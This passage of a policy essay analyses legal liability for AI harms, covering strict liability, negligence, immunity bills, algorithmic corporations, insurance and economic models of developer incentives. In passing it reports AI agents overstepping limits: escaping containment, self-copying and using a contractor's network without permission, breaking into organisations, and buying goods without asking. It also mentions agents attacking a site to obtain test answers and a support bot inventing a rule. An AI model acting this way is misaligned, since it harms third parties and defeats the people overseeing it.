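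The usual reply is that victims can't prove carelessness because the evidence is inside the laboratory. Strict liability isn't the only solution to that problem. An American legislature could apply disclosure rules and presumptions like those in the European product liability directive to negligence claims. These would help a victim of hidden carelessness, but not a victim harmed despite the developer's care. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) frames the argument for compensating that second victim as a question of whether society or the companies seeking vast revenues should carry the risk.

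Pearson (2026) is more worried about the people who use AI, and proposes shielding end users from negligence claims because models are so complicated and unpredictable. The shield would suit the landlord who couldn't see the rent-collection agent's instructions, but it would be too generous to the farmer who had twice watched his drone nearly hit a greenhouse.

#### Immunity in return for disclosure

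Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach to Trahan in 2025. Her bill would give AI developers immunity from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and what they can't do. According to NBC News, the bill does not cover self-driving vehicles or protect developers who act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct. Lummis's office argued that current rules discourage innovation by exposing developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use the tools.

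Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes this kind of immunity as a carrot, in contrast to the stick of liability. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to hide its problems, and immunity might persuade it to publish them.

The bargain is reasonable if the professional can catch the model's mistakes. A lawyer who files a brief that cites invented cases should have checked them. But a patient has no claim against a radiologist who had good reason to trust the tool, and Lummis's bill could prevent a claim against the developer too. The bill would also do little about agents that act without a professional in charge, which cause most of the difficulties here.

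State legislators also disagree. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others offer safe harbours to companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that neither judges nor state legislators have the tools to produce consistent rules. A developer that sells the same model in fifty states could reasonably ask for one federal rule, but that leaves open what the rule should require.

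#### Open-weight models and causation

Strict liability is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it on a cloud company's computers, and the agent harms another company. The original developer may not know that the agent exists and can't switch it off.

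The Future of Life Institute would make the original developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model for five years after release. Developers would object that a stranger's harmful modification could ruin them, so they would stop releasing weights that researchers and small businesses depend on. That would be a serious loss, but a developer that releases weights knows it is giving up control, which seems a poor reason to reduce its responsibility for a catastrophe it could foresee. The argument for exempting open models is stronger for the ordinary harms that the CLAIM Act addresses, because the business that turned the model into an agent is usually easier to find and better able to prevent them.

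Even under a strict rule, the claimant must still prove causation. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a weapon, the developer can argue that the terrorist would have found the same instructions in a textbook. And if dozens of AI agents from different companies worked on the same task, the victim may not be able to tell which of them did the damage.

### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story about this last problem. In 2030, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. When the FBI arrives three months later, those open-source agents no longer exist. The man's home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission, and the agent that made the change is one that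 nobody admits to running.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action by an AI system to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They think the law needs both, because people will not be able to supervise everything their AI agents do.

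Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. The owner would give a managing agent a secure digital certificate, which the agent would need for any transaction in the A-corp's name. The managing agent could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to a set limit.

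The certificate would lead back to the human owners, which would solve thin identification. Thick identification would develop over time. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so the managing agents would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. The survivors would avoid committing torts because paying damages would leave them less to spend on their goals. AI agents would not need to be conscious or care about the law for this to work.

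This would also supply the missing wrongdoer, because an A-corp is a legal person and could owe duties and break them. Courts could then apply the ordinary rules on accessories to anyone who helped it break them.

An agent needs a certificate to sign a lease, but it can break into a server without one. Arbel and colleagues say that if an agent acts without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. A legislature would therefore have to make A-corps liable for what their agents do without signing, and victims would again have to work out whose agents had attacked them.

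The financial incentive also depends on the agent having long-term goals. An agent trying to build up a business over ten years has a reason to keep its A-corp solvent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to one test. An agent with that kind of goal might bankrupt its A-corp if it could finish the task first.

Human owners could also abuse A-corps by putting risky agents in companies with almost no assets, as New York taxi owners once did with their cabs. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), one owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that the company's shortage of money did not by itself entitle the pedestrian to reach the owner's personal assets.

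### Compulsory insurance

The obvious safeguard is to require any company, including an A-corp, to have enough insurance before it may run a dangerous agent. Weil's 2024 paper recommends compulsory insurance for developers, so that payment of damages doesn't depend on how much money the company has left. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for some robots, along with a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. It also raised the idea of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". That idea attracted far more attention, but the European Commission did not adopt it.

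Nuclear power is a closer comparison for the largest risks. Since 1957, American nuclear operators have had to carry financial protection against accidents. Each must now carry its own policy, and all of them contribute to a shared pool if one accident costs more than that policy covers. The pool helps because no single insurer wants to cover a catastrophe. But Congress also capped the industry's total liability, so victims of a very large accident would depend on Congress for any compensation above the cap.

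A similar pool for frontier developers could cover a disaster too large for any one of them to pay for. It would also give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety. A fixed cap would weaken that incentive for the worst accidents.

If insurance were compulsory, a company that couldn't find an insurer couldn't run its agents. Insurers would then have some of the power over AI companies that California's DMV has over Waymo, but they would use it to prevent claims. An insurer has little reason to worry about harm for which nobody can sue, so compulsory insurance would be only as broad as the liability it covers.

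## What each rule would push AI developers to do

A developer may change its plans to avoid paying damages long before anyone sues it. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how different liability rules should affect those plans, and one hypothetical example can show most of their results.

Suppose a developer wants to test how well its new model can hack, and the results would be worth $5 million to it. Without precautions, there is a 2 percent chance that the AI agents will escape and cause $500 million of harm to other companies, so the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $10 million. Containing the agents properly would cost $3 million and cut the chance to 0.5 percent. Extra monitoring would cost another $4 million and cut it to 0.1 percent.

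| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Containment | $3m | $2.5m | $5.5m |
| Containment and monitoring | $7m | $0.5m | $7.5m |

Assume for now that the law covers this kind of loss, that victims can always prove who harmed them, and that the developer cares only about money.

### The Hand formula

*United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947) contains the best-known legal version of this arithmetic. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. He later made up a story to explain his absence.

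The judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He reasoned that the answer depended on the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand held that someone should have been aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

In the hacking test, containment easily passes Hand's test because it costs $3 million and prevents $7.5 million of expected harm. The monitoring fails because it costs $4 million and prevents only $2 million more. Economists compare the cost of each extra precaution with the extra harm it prevents. Comparing totals instead could lead someone to demand both precautions, because together they cost $7 million, which is less than the original $10 million of expected harm.

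Judges rarely make this calculation so explicitly, and nobody could estimate these probabilities precisely for a new model. But a court that reasoned this way would find the developer negligent for leaving out containment, and not for leaving out the monitoring.

### Care and activity

Under a negligence rule, the developer contains its agents and runs the test. It spends $3 million, owes nothing if the agents escape anyway, and is left with $2 million. If it skipped containment, it would face $10 million in expected damages.

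Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Containment is still the cheapest option, but its $3 million cost plus $2.5 million in expected damages is more than the $5 million the test is worth, so the developer cancels the test.

The economist Steven Shavell explained the difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) by separating care, which is how safely someone does a thing, from activity, which is how much of it they do. Both rules lead the developer to take the right amount of care, but only strict liability makes it count the $2.5 million of expected harm that remains. That harm is enough to make the test a net loss for society.

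A court could in theory hold that running the test at all was negligent. But courts seldom ask whether a careful motorist should have driven at all, because they have no good way to judge what the journey was worth. They would find it just as hard to judge how many hacking tests a laboratory should run.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that negligence has the same weakness for any kind of care a court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. At an AI laboratory, this might be how attentively an engineer reads overnight alerts. Strict liability gives the laboratory a reason to improve that attention even if no claimant could prove it was lacking.

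Strict liability also has disadvantages. Victims who could always recover their full losses would have less reason to protect themselves, so economists usually pair strict liability with a defence based on the victim's own carelessness. The developer's test may also benefit others. If the results gave other people $1 million worth of knowledge about making models safe, the test would be worth running, but strict liability would still stop the developer from running it. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents mostly fit ordinary tort law, but that benefits to outsiders are one of the few problems that call for adjustments.

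### A developer with $50 million

If the developer has only $50 million, a $500 million judgment would cost it no more than a $50 million one. Its expected damages are then $1 million without containment and $250,000 with it. Containment saves the developer $750,000 but still costs $3 million, so the developer runs the test uncontained. It expects to make $4 million while exposing other companies to $10 million of expected harm.

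Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this problem affects both rules but is less severe under negligence. Taking proper care frees a developer from liability completely under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. In the example, the difference matters for developers with between $150 million and $200 million in assets.

| Developer's assets | Negligence | Strict liability |
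|---|---|---|
| Under $150m | Runs the test uncontained | Runs the test uncontained |
| $150m to $200m | Contains the agents and runs it | Runs the test uncontained |
| $200m to $400m | Contains the agents and runs it | Contains the agents and runs it |
| Over $400m | Contains the agents and runs it | Cancels the test |

Even a company with $300 million, enough to pay more than half the damages, would run a test that strict liability is supposed to prevent.

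One remedy Shavell considers is compulsory insurance, which works well if the insurer can see what precautions the developer takes. The insurer would charge $2.5 million with containment and $10 million without, and the small developer would cancel the test just as a rich one would. If the insurer can't see the precautions, it has to charge the same price with or without containment, so containment doesn't lower the developer's premium. A developer whose test was worth $12 million would then pay $10 million for the policy and run the test uncontained.

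A tax equal to the expected harm would work much like well-priced insurance, and a company with $50 million could afford it. But the government would have to estimate the probabilities. It could instead order every developer to contain its agents, which requires less information about each company's finances. The small developer would obey and still run the test, because $3 million for containment plus $250,000 in expected damages is less than $5 million.

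### When only one harm in three is traced

Suppose instead that the developer is rich, but victims can trace only one in three disasters to it. This is realistic for hacking, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

Under strict liability, expected damages are now $3.33 million without containment and $0.83 million with it. Containment would save the developer $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer runs the test without containment.

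Under the simplest negligence rule, containment still saves the developer slightly more than it costs, because it removes the whole $3.33 million in expected damages. But containment would prevent only three in four disasters. If good records showed which disasters would have happened anyway, the developer would owe nothing for those. Its expected damages without containment would then fall to $2.5 million, and containment would no longer save it money under negligence either.

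The standard economic answer is to triple the damages, so that the award for the one traced disaster also covers the two that nobody traced. That would come to $1.5 billion, which even fewer developers could pay.

### Rules that reward not looking

Innocent agency mainly restrains users. Someone who uses an AI agent to rob a bank risks prison, just as they would if they duped a courier into doing it. The developer in the example doesn't want its agents to attack anyone, so it faces no prison sentence under this rule, whether or not it contains them.

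Rules that depend on a company's knowledge could discourage it from monitoring its software. If a company is guilty only when someone there knew what its software was doing, reading the logs creates a risk that a manager can avoid by never looking. The rule on wilful blindness doesn't cover a manager who has simply never bought a monitoring system.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows that a company may choose not to monitor its employees even if it is liable regardless of what it knows. In the paper's example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the company can expect to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detecting each offence rises to one in two, because the authorities may obtain what the company finds.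 The company can then expect to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

This problem could be more serious with AI agents. Monitoring deters employees who are afraid of getting caught, but it prevents an AI agent's next offence only if somebody acts on the results, for example by stopping the agent or retraining the model. But a developer that does act can correct every copy of the model at once, which a bank can't do with its traders.

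Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that make wrongdoing harder from those that make it easier to detect. Strict liability encourages the first kind fairly well, because it gives a developer good reason to contain its agents and limit their permissions. It gives the developer much less reason to search old logs for break-ins that nobody has noticed, or to tell the victims.

They prefer a high fine that falls sharply if the company has monitored its people, investigated and reported what it found. In their example, if such a company paid half the usual fine, its expected penalty would drop from one and a half fines to three-quarters of one. Monitoring would then be worthwhile if it cost less than a quarter of a fine. A company that did everything right should still pay something, because otherwise it would have no reason to consider whether it was doing too much of a dangerous activity.

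Arlen and Kraakman are sceptical of promising companies that nobody will use their internal findings against them. Few companies would believe that prosecutors could learn about an offence and then ignore what they knew. Keeping the findings secret would also protect the employees responsible for the offence. American sentencing guidelines already reduce fines for companies that have compliance programmes and report offences, though Arlen and Kraakman thought the existing discounts were poorly designed.

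A duty to report serious incidents could have some of the same effect, provided that the penalty for not reporting exceeded what the company would lose by reporting. But a company that expects nobody to find out may ignore the duty. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that the law deters by expressing social condemnation as well as by imposing penalties, and that both depend on the government reliably detecting misconduct.

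Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit the simplest version of this theory. A company that cared only about expected damages would probably not have told victims who hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic may have been thinking about its reputation, its customers or future regulation, or its staff may have thought that the victims ought to know.

### Vicarious liability and the thin subsidiary

If courts treated AI agents like employees, the companies running them would have a reason to watch them closely enough to stop them before they cause harm.

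The monitoring in the example costs $4 million, which is too much to be worth buying. If a new tool did the same job for $1 million, containment, monitoring and the remaining expected harm would total $4.5 million, so the developer could buy the tool and run the test at a profit. Under negligence, it might wait to buy the tool until courts began to expect it. Vicarious liability, like other kinds of liability without fault, gives developers a reason to look for cheaper safety measures before anyone requires them.

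It also gives developers a reason to put the agent in a separate company. A rich developer that would otherwise cancel the test could set up a subsidiary with $50 million and have it run the test uncontained. The subsidiary would expect to make $4 million. Unless a court made the parent company pay, setting up the subsidiary would be worth more to the developer than any safety measure in the example.

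Handing the agent to a customer could have the same effect if the law treated the customer as the employer. A well-funded customer would probably notice the risk and demand a lower price or a promise of reimbursement, so the developer would bear some of the cost. A customer with almost no assets has little reason to bargain over damages it could never pay. Making the developer liable as well would help if the developer had money at stake and some control over the risk, as Shavell says of vicarious liability generally in his survey.

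### Product liability and models that stay in-house

Product liability gives a developer reason to test safer designs before a claimant's expert does. If a filter would have prevented an injury at little cost, the developer will struggle to explain why it left the filter out. The developer also has reason to warn users about dangers they wouldn't expect. Since adding warnings is much cheaper than redesigning a model, developers may add too many.

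As a side effect, a developer that tests a safer version and rejects it creates good evidence for a future claimant. A cynical company might therefore prefer not to run the comparison, for much the same reason it might prefer not to read its logs.

Buyers who understand the risks will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives companies some reason to make it safer even without liability. Shavell's survey finds that liability matters more when buyers can't judge how safe a particular company's product is, as is surely usual with AI models. Buyers also have little reason to pay extra for the safety of strangers.

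The hacking test involves no buyers, so if product liability were the only rule, the developer would run the test uncontained and keep the full $5 million. A rule that applied only to models for sale could also encourage a developer to keep its most dangerous model for its own use.

General strict liability would close that gap by applying to the test itself. Its distinctive effect is to reward developers for doing less of what is dangerous, for example by cancelling the test, using a weaker model or running fewer agents. Whether this is good for everyone else depends on what people would have learned from the original test.

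### What lawyers and insurers have done

Lawyers' advice gives some early evidence about these predictions. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy uses recent AI cyber incidents to argue that companies should document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an AI agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

This is sensible advice if juries are unpredictable. Suppose the developer contains its agents but fears that a jury would still blame it for an escape. If it thinks the chance of being blamed is above 80 percent, its expected damages exceed $2 million and it cancels the test, as it would under strict liability. If a memo clearly recording why it chose containment and rejected the monitoring cuts that chance to 20 percent, its expected damages fall to $500,000, so the memo is worth far more than it costs to write.

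Such a memo may also improve safety, since someone has to think about the safeguards before writing it. But a developer could equally write it just to impress a future jury. Monroy's advice is good evidence that lawyers expect litigation, but much weaker evidence that laboratories are running safer tests.

Insurers have responded more visibly. Since January 2026, standard wording from the data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Most affected businesses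 had not checked their cover.

Many insurance policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over cyber attacks, professional mistakes and harm to third parties, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Explicit exclusions may cause disputes too. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over the new wording now that businesses use AI for everything from marketing to screening job applicants. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest in the matter because brokers make money by arranging cover, but his warning is plausible. For example, if an employee sends a defamatory email that an AI system drafted, it isn't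 obvious whether AI caused the claim.

The exclusions are roughly what one would expect from insurers that can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, believes insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Hinton also reports that standard cyber security controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, an insurer learns little about AI risk from its usual questions about passwords and backups.

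Kenneally says most companies have not bought AI-specific insurance. The judgment-proof theory is one possible explanation. For the developer with $50 million, full insurance for a contained test would cost $2.5 million, and nine-tenths of that would go toward losses beyond what the developer could pay. But companies may also find the policies too expensive or believe their existing policies still cover them, so low sales don't prove the theory.

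Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy with the company Armilla, which first assesses the customer's AI model. The policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. This comes closer to the arrangement Shavell recommends, because the insurer looks at the risk before pricing it. But a chatbot's accuracy is much easier to measure than the chance that a thousand agents will escape from a test.

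An insurance exclusion doesn't change who is liable. A rich company that loses its cover has more reason to be careful, since it must pay for accidents itself. If a small company loses its cover, the only effect may be that victims have less money to claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation discuss a no-fault compensation fund as a "net" for victims, which would pay them quickly without proof of fault. But if every developer contributed the same amount, a developer would gain nothing from containment.

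### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI changed its service repeatedly after Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024. It announced new safety features as the lawsuit became public, and in December, within days of another family's lawsuit, it described a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a change it had announced the month before.

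These responses are close to what the theory predicts. A separate model for teenagers is the kind of alternative design a product liability claimant would ask for, and ending the conversations is a reduction in activity. The company gave up a part of its service that many users liked, which is more persuasive evidence for the theory than another warning label would have been.

But the company faced other pressure besides the lawsuits. By the time of the ban, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. The day before the company's announcement, senators introduced a bill to keep such chatbots away from minors. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The ban came more than five months after Judge Conway let Garcia's case proceed, so its timing fits the regulatory pressure better than her ruling.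 The lawsuits probably helped cause the press coverage and political interest, so it is impossible to say how much the company would have done just to avoid damages.

Companies also change their products when nobody sues. Americans for Responsible Innovation describe a 2021 incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Amazon quickly updated the software after press coverage. In 2025 a support chatbot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule that customers could use only one device. Many cancelled their subscriptions, and the company apologised, gave refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. Cursor's customers could see the problem and leave, which strangers harmed by an AI agent can't do.

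The threat of liability may lead a company to add a safeguard, but the safeguard can fail and the company can still cause the harm. OpenAI had designed its Operator agent to ask permission before spending money, but in February 2025 the agent bought a reporter $31.43 worth of eggs without asking.

### Evidence from older industries

Courts have so far decided too few AI cases for anyone to measure how liability affects investment in safety. Studies of other industries support parts of the theory, though not always strongly.

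Car accidents provide some evidence on whether liability makes people more careful. Some American states limit lawsuits between drivers and have each driver's own insurer pay for injuries instead. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) found that these no-fault systems were associated with more fatal accidents, as expected if drivers take less care when they are harder to sue. But a RAND study by David Loughran in the same year found no clear effect on accidents. Drivers also have a strong reason to avoid crashes regardless of the law, since they could be hurt themselves. A developer's staff usually lack that reason because they are nowhere near the people their agents might harm.

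The evidence on judgment-proof companies is better. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to have financial backing, which made it harder for them to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers produced less and caused less environmental damage, while most large producers changed little. The theory predicts this, because large producers already had enough assets to lose. However, the study is evidence for combining liability with a regulatory requirement, as Texas did, and not for lawsuits alone.

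Companies also seem to respond by moving risks to separate companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. That is a large effect to attribute to one cause, since companies contract work out for many other reasons. But the estimate suggests that some companies do use thin subsidiaries to avoid liability.

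The most relevant study for AI developers may be *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), which examines medical implants. When a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont generally won, but the cases were expensive, and it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The study found that innovation in the affected implants then fell sharply. A large model developer facing lawsuits over its customers' products might likewise stop supplying small medical companies, including those whose products were safe.
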